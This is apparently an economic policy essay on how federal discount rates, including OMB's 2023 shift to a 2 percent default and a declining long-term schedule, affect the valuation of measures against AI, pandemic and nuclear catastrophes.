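The main objection is that nobody has measured the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley judge that the package would achieve at least this much, and the benefit is proportional to the reduction. If the true figure is 0.01 percentage points, the package's costs exceed its benefits at every discount rate OMB has used.

They reply with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds like ours, which differ only in the things we are uncertain about. Each possibility is true in a share of the worlds that matches how likely it is on the evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 of every 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

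The size of the risk provides a better defense. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if it is constant. The package would then have to remove only about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems plausible for $400 billion. However, Ord's estimates are also judgments, and Shulman and Thornley call those for AI the most speculative. There are also reasons to think the risk is lower this decade than in later ones.

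Economists have no standard answer to this problem. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh said that catastrophic risks often involve Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the probabilities the way an insurer would. He still opposed abandoning benefit-cost analysis, because it offers a disciplined way to think about how much humanity would lose. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust a single result. The smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost is more useful, because readers can compare it with the reduction they expect.

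A package can also pass a cost-benefit test while some of its parts fail. Parson criticized Posner's quick method for comparing total spending with the total loss instead of estimating what more spending would achieve, and the same criticism applies here. The pandemic measures cost about $300 billion and would have to lower the risk by 0.046 percentage points to justify that cost at 7 percent. If the AI and nuclear measures provided 0.06 of the 0.1 points, the remaining 0.04 would be worth $258 billion at 7 percent and $378 billion at 3 percent, so the pandemic measures would pass only at the lower rate.

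The effects of the parts may also overlap. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, the risk from engineered pathogens is 1 percent, and either safer research or an early-warning network would halve it. If the government adopts only one of these, the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other lowers it by only a further 0.25 points.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have an answer that doesn't rely on unprecedented disasters. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures Shulman and Thornley propose cost slightly less than that. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison because both the cost and the benefit are yearly. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, while AI has no similar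 record, so the pandemic measures would have to prevent one in five, which is ambitious but much easier to assess than the risk of human extinction.

A benefit-cost practitioner also told Shulman and Thornley that he thought 7 percent was the wrong rate because it reflects investors' dislike of risk as well as the value of time. OMB had proposed a 1.7 percent rate for effects within thirty years about three weeks after the calculation appeared. Under the proposal, agencies would account for displaced investment separately by multiplying costs by a shadow price of capital, which the practitioner put between 1 and 1.2. Even at 1.2, which raises the cost to $480 billion, the package would return about $2.24 per dollar, compared with $1.61 in the original calculation.

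He was more worried about the probabilities, which he expected critics to attack as too speculative during public comment, OIRA's review and the lawsuits that follow most major rules. He advised reporting the break-even reduction in risk, which agencies can calculate without first agreeing on how likely the catastrophe is.

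## The 2023 change to a 2 percent default rate

OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 on April 6, 2023, that replaced the 3 and 7 percent discount rates with a single default rate of 1.7 percent. After comments from the public and nine peer reviewers, it issued the final text on November 9 with a rate of 2 percent. The new rate applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules from January 1, 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The Trump administration revoked the revision early in 2025, so the 2 percent rate applied to those final rules for only a few weeks.

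### From 3 percent to 2 percent

OMB kept the main idea behind the 3 percent rate, a thirty-year average of the real yield on ten-year Treasury debt. But the 2003 calculation subtracted actual inflation from the yield on ordinary notes, even though buyers accept that yield based on the inflation they expect.

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) avoid the problem. The government raises the amount it owes on them in line with consumer prices, so their yield is already real. In an appendix to the final circular, OMB (2023) used TIPS yields for 2003 to 2022 and the older method for 1993 to 2002, for which it had no TIPS data. The average was 1.7 percent, the same as in the draft.

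The other 0.3 points came from a change of price index. TIPS follow the consumer price index (CPI), but OMB decided that the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index was a better measure of inflation. As Febrizio and colleagues explain, the PCE index better reflects how people switch between goods when prices change, such as buying chicken when beef gets expensive. PCE inflation is about 0.3 points a year lower than CPI inflation, so a bond that pays 1.7 percent more than CPI inflation pays about 2.0 percent more than PCE inflation.

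Both changes raised the rate. OMB acknowledged in the preamble to its draft that the exact 2003 method would have given 1.4 percent. It is therefore hard to argue that OMB changed the method to get a low rate.

The choice of years matters more. Starting in 1968 instead of 1993 includes the very high real interest rates of the 1980s, so it gives a rate between 2.0 and 2.75 percent, depending on the measure of inflation. But relatively safe assets around the world paid an average of only about 0.8 percent from 1900 to 2016.

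OMB could also have used current market rates. If markets are efficient, today's yield predicts future rates better than any historical average, though OMB doubted that this holds in turbulent times. At the end of February 2023, ten-year TIPS yielded 1.49 percent and thirty-year TIPS 1.57 percent. The small difference suggests that a catastrophe thirty years away should be discounted at about the same rate as one ten years away. OMB's final schedule lowers the rate only for effects after 2079.

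The 3 percent rate had stayed the same for twenty years, even though one common measure of the real return on government debt was below 3 percent in every quarter of that period, according to OIRA's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023). To keep the new rate current, OMB planned to recalculate it every three years, starting in 2026. An agency that had already sent OMB a proposed rule could generally use the old rate for the final rule.

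In the draft, OMB also discussed a different approach, the Ramsey formula, which builds the discount rate from three parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + (how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer × growth in consumption per person)

Pure time preference is a preference for having well-being sooner, regardless of how rich people are. Cordes, one of the peer reviewers, notes that the British government gets its 3.5 percent rate by multiplying growth of 2.0 percent by an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.0, then adding a time preference of 1.5 percent.

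The formula is hard to reconcile with American bond yields. Elsewhere in the draft, OMB set the second term at 1.4. With 2 percent growth, the formula gives 2.8 percent before time preference, so matching a 2 percent rate would require a time preference of minus 0.8 percent. That would mean people prefer later well-being to present well-being, which OMB considered implausible. OMB removed most of the discussion of the formula from the final text.

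### Why OMB dropped the 7 percent rate

Agencies had used the 7 percent rate to account for both displaced investment and risk. OMB now wanted them to account for displaced investment with the shadow price of capital, and for risk with certainty equivalents, which are guaranteed benefits worth as much as the uncertain ones they replace.

Even when a rule's costs displace investment, a 7 percent rate makes sense only if the rule's benefits do not add to investment. OMB pointed out that they may, and gave as one example a rule that requires power companies to cut the sulfur dioxide emissions that cause acid rain. Less acid rain would make buildings and machines last longer, so the rule's benefits would include some capital.

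Preventing a catastrophe would also preserve the value of existing investments. An event that kills 5 billion people would leave many factories without workers or customers. Using a 7 percent rate accounts for the investment that the country loses by paying for prevention, but not for the investment that prevention saves.

OMB also agreed with earlier critics that 7 percent overstates what private investment is worth to society, because part of the private return reflects risk, market power and pollution.

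### A worked example of the shadow price of capital

In the draft revision, OMB suggested that agencies try shadow prices of 1.0, which leaves the cost unchanged, and 1.2, which counts a dollar of displaced investment as $1.20.

A value of 1.2 is much lower than the $2.33 in the earlier example, where an investment produced 7 cents a year forever. Real equipment wears out. Suppose that a $100 machine produces $12 of consumption in its first year and 8 percent less each year after that. At a 2 percent discount rate, everything it will ever produce is worth:

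$12 / (0.02 + 0.08) = $120

The shadow price is therefore 1.2 under a simple model on which OMB asked for comments. OMB based its own figure on a more elaborate model, which also counts what people would earn by reinvesting the proceeds.

Now suppose that a rule requires AI companies to spend $100 million on safety tests today, and that the tests prevent expected losses of $140 million in ten years. At a 2 percent discount rate the benefit is worth $114.8 million. The rule's net benefit depends on who gives up what:

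| Assumption | Cost | Present value of benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on investment | $100 million | $114.8 million | $14.8 million |
| Half of the cost displaces investment | $110 million | $114.8 million | $4.8 million |
| The whole cost displaces investment | $120 million | $114.8 million | −$5.2 million |
| The whole benefit adds to investment | $100 million | $137.8 million | $37.8 million |

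The last two rows are the extreme cases that OMB encouraged agencies to test when they expect large effects on capital but have not estimated them. The rule's costs exceed its benefits in one of these cases, so the agency would need to find out how the companies would pay. At the old 7 percent rate, the benefit would be worth $71 million, which is $29 million less than the cost.

The change matters more for a distant danger. If the whole cost displaces investment, a benefit thirty years away must be worth at least $217 million to justify the $100 million cost under the new method, compared with $761 million at a 7 percent rate. The new method is stricter than a 7 percent rate only for benefits that come within about four years.

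The right multiplier is uncertain. Resources for the Future, a research institute whose work OMB had used to get 1.2, commented that the figure was out of date and that its researchers now preferred 1.1. Estimates in other studies that OMB cited range from 1.1 to 2.2 for an economy without foreign investment. OMB included 1.0 because a rule might displace almost no investment if foreign lenders can freely replace the money that Americans no longer supply. It cited economists who had concluded in the 1990s that capital already moved freely enough between countries for displacement to be a minor concern.

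The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, describes the 7 percent rate as a way to accommodate economists who base discounting on opportunity cost. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's comment, Broughel (2023) agreed with OMB that 7 percent should not serve as a social discount rate, but he wanted agencies to count the opportunity cost of capital as interest that builds up over time, rather than as a multiplier of 1 or 1.2.

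The disagreement is partly about reinvestment. If investors would have earned 7 percent and reinvested all of it for thirty years, each displaced dollar would have grown to $7.61, which is worth $4.20 today at a 2 percent discount rate. The correct multiplier would then be 4.2, and the analysis would give the same answer as discounting at 7 percent. If investors would have spent much of the return, or if foreign investors would have replaced their money, the multiplier would be lower. Broughel is right that a fixed multiplier can miss a loss that grows, but a 7 percent rate is correct only if people reinvest everything until the benefit arrives and the full 7 percent is a gain to society.

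### Risk and certainty equivalents

In 2023 OMB dropped its general assumption that society is risk neutral, citing evidence that people dislike risk in many areas of life. Agencies could instead convert an uncertain benefit into its certainty equivalent and discount that amount at the risk-free rate of 2 percent.

To do this, an analyst needs to know how much more a dollar is worth to people when they are poor. OMB used an elasticity of 1.4, which means that when income rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 percent. The figure is the average of estimates from nine studies, which range from 0.5 to 4.

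Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a slump ten years from now in which everyone's income is a tenth lower. At an elasticity of 1.4, a dollar is worth about 16 percent more in the slump than in normal times. Consider two programs that each pay $100 on average:

- A relief program pays $1,000 if the slump happens and nothing otherwise. Its certainty equivalent is about $114, which has a present value of $94.
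- A road pays $111 if there is no slump and nothing otherwise. Its certainty equivalent is about $98, which has a present value of $81.

An analyst could get the same present values by discounting the average payment of $100 at 0.7 percent for the relief program and 2.2 percent for the road. The relief program resembles insurance because it pays when people are badly off.

OMB also allowed agencies to adjust the discount rate itself. In its revision of Circular A-94, OMB (2023) set a rate of 2.0 percent for benefits and costs already in certainty equivalents and 3.1 percent for those that are not. Agencies could also calculate a rate for a specific project. The standard model that OMB used starts with the risk-free rate and adds the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, multiplied by the correlation between the project's net benefits and the market.

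Most public investments pay more in good times, so the correlation is positive and the rate is above 2 percent. A project that pays more in bad times has a negative correlation, and the same formula gives a rate below 2 percent. For example, a market premium of 5 percent and a correlation of minus 0.2 would give a rate of 1 percent. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2025) reports that Christina Romer, a Berkeley economist and peer reviewer, wrote that a project's risk could justify a rate above or below the default.

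OMB preferred certainty equivalents partly because a higher discount rate implies that risk compounds every year. The extra 1.1 points in Circular A-94 take 10 percent off a benefit ten years away and 27 percent off one thirty years away, even if the later benefit is no riskier. Romer replied that certainty equivalents would be much harder for agencies to calculate and might lead them to understate risk. She wanted a default rate that included a risk adjustment, which agencies could change when they had a reason to.

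### Is preventing a catastrophe like insurance?

Some measures, such as emergency food stocks, would be most valuable after a disaster, when survivors are poor. At OMB's elasticity of 1.4, an extra dollar would be worth about 2.6 times as much to survivors whose incomes had fallen by half. An agency that values the food at ordinary prices and discounts it at 2 percent would badly underestimate the benefit.

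Prevention is less straightforward because most of the benefit is lives saved, and the VSL already reflects how much people dislike the risk of death. OMB recommended adjusting for risk only when a value does not already account for it. An agency that used the VSL and then lowered the discount rate because people dislike the risk of death would count that dislike twice.

The VSL does not account for how a catastrophe would kill billions of people at once and ruin the economy for the survivors. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (Viscusi 2025) defends ignoring risk when losses are spread broadly across the population, but not when individuals suffer large losses. A catastrophe would impose large losses on individuals, while the cost of preventing it could be spread over every taxpayer. This supports a rate below 2 percent, at least for the economic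 losses.

Rapid progress in AI might make people much richer and also make a catastrophe more likely. Prevention would then matter mainly in futures where people would otherwise have been rich, and an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. If incomes had doubled by then, an extra dollar would be worth only 38 percent as much as it is now. But people would also pay more for safety. If the value of a statistical life rose in proportion to income, as the Transportation Department assumes, the two effects together would make saving a life worth about 76 percent as much as it is today.

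Whether the right rate is above or below 2 percent therefore depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. A rate below 2 percent is easiest to defend when the catastrophe would leave survivors poor and AI would not have made people rich beforehand. It is harder to defend when a long boom would come before the catastrophe and the analysis counts only deaths.

### The peer reviewers

OIRA reported that more than one hundred economists signed a comment supporting the lower rate, on the grounds that real interest rates had been falling for a long time and markets expected them to stay low. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center found that fewer than 200 of the nearly 4,500 public comments were unique, so the response as a whole was less informative than its size suggests.

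The nine peer reviewers wrote separately in July 2023. Blomquist, who was one of them, later collected what they had said about the draft rate of 1.7 percent:

| Reviewer | Main rate | Other advice on rates |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Aldy | Lower than before, no figure | Use several rates |
| Glenn Blomquist | At least 3.4 percent | Test at least one alternative |
| Cary Coglianese | No single rate | Consider keeping 3 percent as one of them |
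| Joseph Cordes | 3 percent | Test 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent |
| Scott Farrow | 3 percent | Test others that analysts can justify |
| Kenneth Gillingham | 2 percent | Use the shadow price of capital |
| William Pizer | 3 percent, including risk | Test 2 and 4.5 percent |
| Christina Romer | 2 to 3 percent before risk | Publish yearly benefits and costs |
| Kip Viscusi | 2 percent | Also report 3 percent |

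Blomquist slightly overstates the reviewers' agreement in seeing a near consensus on a main rate of about 3 percent. Gillingham and Viscusi chose 2 percent. Pizer started from a risk-free rate of 2 percent, the rate OMB adopted, and added a risk premium of about one point to reach 3 percent. The reviewers largely agreed that 1.7 percent was too low and too precise. None of the passages Blomquist quotes recommends going back to 7 percent, and Gillingham explicitly advised against it.

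Several reviewers thought a figure like 1.7 percent was too precise, given the uncertainty about the right rate. OMB's final figure was 2 percent. Cordes describes the change as rounding up, though OMB's stated reason was the new price index. The change had little effect on near-term benefits. It lowered the present value of a benefit ten years away by 3 percent and one thirty years away by 8 percent.

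### Cheap money and household borrowing

Viscusi, Cordes and Romer also objected to the years used for the average. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve kept interest rates low and bought large amounts of government debt, which pushed yields down further. If that policy was temporary, an average that includes those years is too low. Viscusi pointed out that the average for the thirty years from 1985 to 2014 is about 3 percent.

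OMB had answered in the preamble that real rates began falling about twenty years before the 2007 recession, and that they fell in other rich countries too. Later figures support OMB's position. The Federal Reserve stopped adding to its bond holdings in 2022, yet OMB's forecast for ten-year Treasury notes in 2026 was still only 1.6 percent after inflation. The bond purchases may have lowered the average somewhat, but real rates have not returned to 3 percent without them.

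*Comments for the Record*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, raised the related objection that a thirty-year average barely reflects the recent rise in inflation and interest rates. This is true of any long average, but it made little difference here because the real yield in February 2023, after most of that rise, was still slightly below the average.

Another objection was that Treasury yields are a poor guide to how most households value future money. A family that pays 20 percent interest on a credit card cannot borrow at 2 percent and may value money now much more than money later. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published a comment recommending rates of 3 and 5 percent for this reason. John Graham, who ran OIRA when it introduced the 3 percent rate, also signed a comment favoring 3 and 5 percent and was no longer asking for 7 percent.

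OMB was wary of inferring a social discount rate from how individuals borrow, because studies of their behavior might not apply to the people a regulation affects and might miss other reasons for that behavior. For example, someone who takes out an expensive loan to fix a car may just need the car to get to work. But the Treasury market also leaves out many low-income people, which was one of Gillingham's reasons for preferring 2 percent to 1.7 percent.

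### One rate or several

Most of the reviewers wanted agencies to report results at more than one rate. Viscusi argued for adding 3 percent so that readers could compare new rules with old ones and later administrations with different views could still use the results. He also warned that courts might overturn a rule if an agency defended its discount rate only by citing OMB, without good economic evidence. A company suing over an expensive AI rule would have a strong incentive to make this argument.

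OMB still chose a single default. That prevents agencies from picking whichever rate favors their rule, but it can hide how much a close result depends on the rate. If a measure costs $100 million today and brings a benefit of $130 million in ten years, with no effect on investment, the discounted benefit exceeds the cost by $7 million at 2 percent but falls $3 million short at 3 percent.

Romer's suggestion would largely solve this problem. If an agency published a table of its estimated benefits and costs for each year before discounting, anyone could apply another rate in a few minutes. For a measure against an AI catastrophe, the table would also show how many deaths the agency expected the measure to prevent in each year.

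## Declining rates and proposals for a zero rate

In the 2023 revision, OMB's 2 percent rate applied only to effects through 2079. After that the rate fell in steps, reaching 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. OMB lowered it because of uncertainty about future interest rates, which economists had argued justifies a lower rate for distant effects. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wanted OMB to consider a zero rate for irreversible harms.

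### Averaging discount factors

Suppose that the right discount rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal odds, and that an agency must decide now how much to pay for a benefit of $1 million. The obvious approach is to discount at the average rate of 4 percent. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that the agency should instead average the discount factors. This is the same as calculating the present value at each rate and averaging the results:

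| Delay | Value at 1 percent | Value at 7 percent | Average of the two values | Effective rate | Value at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5 percent | $676,000 |
| 30 years | $742,000 | $131,000 | $437,000 | 2.8 percent | $308,000 |
| 100 years | $370,000 | $1,200 | $185,000 | 1.7 percent | $20,000 |

The effective rate is the single rate that would produce the average value. At ten years, both possibilities contribute a lot to the average, so the effective rate is not far below 4 percent. At a hundred years, the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the value at 1 percent. Halving a value over a century has the same effect as adding 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate, so the effective rate is 1.7 percent. Over longer periods the halving adds less per year, and the effective rate approaches 1 percent.

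In *Discounting the distant future*, Newell and Pizer (2003) used rates of 1% and 7% to value a benefit of $1,000 in 200 years. With continuous compounding, the benefit is worth $68 today if the analyst averages the two discount factors, but 34 cents if the analyst uses the average rate of 4%.

Weitzman proved the result for any set of possible rates. If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ and produces a discount factor aⱼ by year t, the effective rate for that year alone is:

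w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ..., where wⱼ = pⱼaⱼ / (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + ...)

Each rate's weight is its probability multiplied by its discount factor, divided by the sum of these products for all the rates. High rates lose weight over time because their discount factors shrink faster. In the example, the 1 percent rate has about 65 percent of the weight in year 11, so the rate for that year alone is about 3.1 percent. By year 100, the 1 percent rate has more than 99 percent of the weight, and the rate for that year is 1.02 percent.

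The argument for declining rates doesn't support a low rate for the near future. If people know the rate for the next few decades, they should apply it in full to those decades, even when they are valuing something that happens much later. Weitzman thought the distant future was different because its technology is hard to foresee. People in the 1890s could hardly have imagined computers or airplanes. People in the 2090s might have unimaginable technology that earns huge returns, or they might find the world crowded and polluted and be disappointed by slow progress.

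### The 2023 schedule

To apply this idea, OMB kept the rate at 2 percent for thirty years and then simulated 100,000 paths for it. On each path, the long-run trend moved up or down at random, typically by about 0.2 percentage points a year, with shorter cycles added. The trend could drift by about one percentage point in 25 years and two in a century. OMB did not let the rate go below zero. It averaged the discount factors across all the paths and calculated each year's rate from the averages.

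The last column of the table gives the amount by which the schedule raises the present value of a benefit in the final year of each period, compared with a flat 2 percent rate:

| Years | Discount rate | Increase in present value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2079 | 2.0 percent | None |
| 2080–2094 | 1.9 percent | 1 percent |
| 2095–2105 | 1.8 percent | 4 percent |
| 2106–2115 | 1.7 percent | 7 percent |
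| 2116–2125 | 1.6 percent | 11 percent |
| 2126–2134 | 1.5 percent | 16 percent |
| 2135–2143 | 1.4 percent | 22 percent |
| 2144–2153 | 1.3 percent | 31 percent |
| 2154–2163 | 1.2 percent | 42 percent |
| 2164–2172 | 1.1 percent | 54 percent |

Each rate applies only to its own years. To find the value in 2026 of $1 million in 2150, an analyst discounts at 1.3 percent back to 2143, then at 1.4 percent back to 2134, and so on, ending with 2 percent from 2079 back to 2026. The result is about $110,000, compared with $86,000 at a flat 2 percent. Mistakenly using 1.3 percent for the whole period would give $202,000.

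For an AI catastrophe before 2080, the schedule gives the same result as a flat 2 percent rate. The measures described earlier, which prevent a global catastrophe at the end of a decade, are worth $1.04 trillion under both. The decline matters only if an agency counts losses that occur after 2079, such as the income that survivors' descendants would otherwise have earned.

Even for those losses, the decline matters less than the change in the main rate. Lowering the main rate from 3 to 2 percent raises the 2026 value of preventing a loss in 2126 by 165 percent. The declining schedule adds another 12 percent.

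### Is the schedule too sensitive to its assumptions?

Cordes noted that published research gives some support to declining rates, but he worried that their level and pattern depend heavily on the assumed distribution of future rates. He thought OMB had given little justification for its draft schedule, which fell from 1.7 to 1.0 percent.

OMB acknowledged part of the problem in its *Preamble* (2023). The discount rate declines faster if the long-run trend varies more from year to year. The rule against negative rates also has a large effect, and loosening it would make the schedule fall more steeply.

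Newell and Pizer had already found that the choice of interest-rate model strongly affects estimates of climate damage. Using two centuries of US interest rates, they compared a model in which changes in the rate are permanent with one in which the rate slowly returns to an average. Starting from 4 percent, the effective rate in the first model falls to 2 percent after 100 years and 1 percent after 200. In the second, it stays above 3 percent for 200 years. Compared with a constant 4 percent rate, the first model nearly doubles the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, while the second raises it by only 14 percent.

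Newell and Pizer could not tell from the data which model was right. Their best estimate was that about 98 percent of a departure from the average rate survives from one year to the next, so half of it would remain after 34 years. That is hard to distinguish from a change that never fades. They preferred the model in which changes never fade because they considered recent rates a better guide to the future than rates from the distant past.

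Cordes's criticism is fair for the 22nd century. In OMB's defense, it deliberately chose a low figure for how much the trend varies, and its scheduled rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points in 150 years. In other recent models it cited, the rate falls by 1 to 2 points over several hundred years. Still, Viscusi thought courts would be especially likely to question long-term rates that differ from the main rate.

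### A calculation that gives the opposite answer

The economist Christian Gollier found a similar calculation in which the effective rate rises over time. The analyst calculates how much the cost would grow if invested, instead of discounting the benefit back to today. After 100 years, a dollar grows to $2.70 at 1 percent and $868 at 7 percent. The average is $435, which implies a yearly rate of 6.3 percent, and the rate rises toward 7 percent over longer periods. On this reasoning, agencies should discount the distant future at the highest possible rate. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, also objected that Weitzman had simply assumed that society should accept any project with a positive expected net present value.

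Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009) by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth in each possible future. The $868 arrives only in a future where a century of 7 percent returns has made everyone very rich. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, $868 in that future is worth no more than $2.70 in the poorer one. With this correction, both calculations give the same effective rate, which declines toward the lowest possible rate as long as changes in the rate are at least partly permanent.

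Weitzman's original argument also assumed that a project's payoff is unrelated to how the future turns out, which may not hold for AI, though he thought his basic point would survive without this assumption. Advanced AI could both raise the return on investment and create the danger. If the benefit in the example above were $2 million at a 7 percent rate and nothing at 1 percent, the average benefit would still be $1 million, but its present value at a delay of 100 years would be about $1,200 instead of $185,000. But people in the richer future would pay much more for safety, which would offset some of this difference. OMB's schedule reflects only uncertainty about the rate, so an agency would have to analyze any link between the rate and the benefit separately.

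### Time inconsistency

In 2003, OMB cited time inconsistency as a reason to keep its usual rates for effects on later generations. Newell and Pizer illustrate the problem with someone who always discounts the next 100 years at 5 percent and later years at zero. In 2000, this person would accept a $1 loss in 2150 in return for a $2 gain in 2200, because both dates are more than a century away. By 2065, the years from 2150 to 2165 fall within the next century and are discounted at 5 percent, which makes the $2 gain worth less than the $1 loss. The person now wants to cancel the deal, although only the date has changed.

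Newell and Pizer reply that uncertainty is a different reason for a declining rate. The person in their example can predict the change of mind in advance, whereas someone who follows Weitzman's argument changes a decision only after learning more about interest rates. Newell and Pizer compare this to buying insurance, which may seem wasteful after a year without an accident but was sensible when it was bought.

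The reply is a better defense of Weitzman than of OMB. OMB assumed the rate would not change for thirty years and planned to recalculate the schedule every three. If the rate was still 2 percent in 2026, as assumed, the same method would have started the decline about three years later. Some rates for the 22nd century would then have gone up even though nobody had learned anything unexpected. But the higher rates would have lowered the present value of a benefit in 2172 by less than 3 percent, and they would not have changed the value of preventing a catastrophe before 2080.

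### A zero rate for irreversible harm

The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the declining schedule but asked OMB to consider a zero rate for rules that involve irreversible harm (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023, *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*). This would include any rule that changes the probability of such harm, so a rule that made an AI catastrophe less likely would qualify.

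Winter and colleagues start from a common reason for discounting, that people can invest a resource today and have more of it later. If a society uses up a nonrenewable resource, it has none left to invest. They conclude that the resource is worth the same in every period, so an agency should not discount its loss. They cite the economist William Baumol, who in 1968 reserved low discount rates for irreversible effects, and Heinzerling, who drew on his work to recommend a zero rate.

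People can invest the money a rule would cost, even though they can't invest an extinct species or a person who has died. Suppose a rule costs $100 million today and prevents an irreversible loss worth $1 billion in 200 years. The rule easily passes at a zero discount rate. But if the government invested the $100 million at 2 percent instead, it would have about $5.2 billion by then. People at that time would rather have the money, assuming the loss is worth only $1 billion to them.

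Irreversibility is a good reason to question that assumption. OMB noted in its preamble that later generations could be richer and still worse off if they lack things that money cannot replace. The analyst can account for this by assigning the loss a higher value in later years, without changing the discount rate. If that value grows at 2 percent a year, it exactly cancels a 2 percent discount rate, as if the loss were not discounted. A zero rate overstates the loss if its value grows more slowly than that and understates it if its value grows faster.

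For deaths, the 2023 discount rate of 2 percent came close to the zero rate that Winter and colleagues wanted. If incomes and the value of a statistical life both grow by 2 percent a year, the effective discount rate on lives is about zero, compared with 4.9 percent under a 7 percent discount rate.

The proposal also needs a narrower definition of irreversible harm. Winter and colleagues want a zero rate only in limited cases, such as the exhaustion of resources and the extinction of species. But every death is irreversible, so the rule as they state it could cover seat belts and smoke alarms. An agency would have to explain why a death in an AI catastrophe deserves a different discount rate from a death in a car crash.

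In a footnote, Winter and colleagues acknowledge Sunstein and Rowell's warning that a zero rate can lead agencies to postpone protection. This problem, called the Keeler-Cretin paradox, is real when the harm has a known date. If an aquifer will run dry in 2126 and an agency discounts the cost of saving it but not the loss, the best plan is always to wait until the last possible moment. The paradox matters little for a catastrophe that could happen in any year.

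The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives another reason for a positive rate: the government pays interest when it borrows. This reason applies whether or not the harm is reversible.

There is also a moral argument for setting one part of the discount rate, pure time preference, to zero. Newell and Pizer report that Frank Ramsey considered it "ethically indefensible" to count later generations' well-being for less just because it comes later. The other part of the rate in Ramsey's formula is the elasticity multiplied by growth in consumption per person. With OMB's elasticity of 1.4 and growth of 2 percent a year, the discount rate would still be 2.8 percent. If consumption per person were shrinking by 1 percent a year, the rate would be minus 1.4 percent.

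### How much a zero rate adds

The practical importance of a zero rate depends on the delay:

| Delay | Present value of $1 million at 2 percent | Value at zero compared with 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $820,000 | 22 percent higher |
| 30 years | $552,000 | 81 percent higher |
| 100 years | $138,000 | 7 times as high |
| 200 years | $19,000 | 52 times as high |

For a catastrophe ten years away, a zero rate raises the benefit of the measures in the earlier example from $1.04 trillion to $1.27 trillion. It would change the decision only if the measures cost between those two amounts. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package passes the cost-benefit test at either rate. For an event two centuries away, a zero rate would let a measure cost 52 times as much and still pass, so the arguments about irreversibility and later generations become decisive.

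### Explicit treatment of catastrophic risk

Winter and colleagues also asked OMB to tell agencies more clearly when to analyze catastrophic and existential risks. OMB's draft told agencies to include all the important effects likely to result from a rule, and added a footnote about catastrophes that might harm later generations. Winter and colleagues worried that an agency could dismiss a catastrophe as unlikely and leave it out. They wanted OMB to say that "important" and "likely" effects include catastrophic threats with a very low probability, to consider setting a minimum number of years for every analysis, and to review even minor rules that might affect such risks.

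These requests could matter more than the discount rate for some AI rules. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023), a forum post on the draft, points out that a low rate has no effect on losses that the agency never counts. OMB had written in the preamble that the 2003 circular gave no explicit guidance on unlikely events with severe consequences, and had asked for suggestions. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), OMB told agencies in the final text not to end an analysis before it had captured all the benefits and costs that could affect a decision. This addresses the main concern behind setting a minimum number of years, but agencies still decide which effects are important enough to count.

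Winter and colleagues were less persuasive in recommending the British government's approach. British guidance raises the discount rate to allow for the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out all the returns from a project. That is reasonable for a new railway, which would be useless after such an event, but not for a measure meant to prevent the event. A greater danger would raise the rate, so the agency would place less value on the benefits of removing that danger.

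## How much the rate matters when the risk falls within decades

For a benefit in the next few decades, federal guidance since 2003 has used discount rates of 2, 3 or 7 percent. The table gives the discount factor at each rate:

| Delay | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | Value at 2 percent compared with 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 1.3 times |
| 10 years | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.508 | 1.6 times |
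| 20 years | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.258 | 2.6 times |
| 30 years | 0.552 | 0.412 | 0.131 | 4.2 times |
| 50 years | 0.372 | 0.228 | 0.034 | 11 times |
| 100 years | 0.138 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 120 times |

Each extra year of delay increases the ratio between the present values at 2 and 7 percent by about 5 percent. The choice of rate therefore matters little for an AI catastrophe expected in 2036 and much more for one expected in 2076. An analyst needs some idea of when the catastrophe would happen to know which row applies.

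### Forecasts of advanced AI

Most published forecasts give a date for the arrival of very capable AI, not for a catastrophe. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a survey in which machine learning researchers gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 37 years, or by 2059. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A benefit 37 years away keeps 48 percent of its value at a 2 percent discount rate and 8 percent at a 7 percent rate, an almost sixfold difference.

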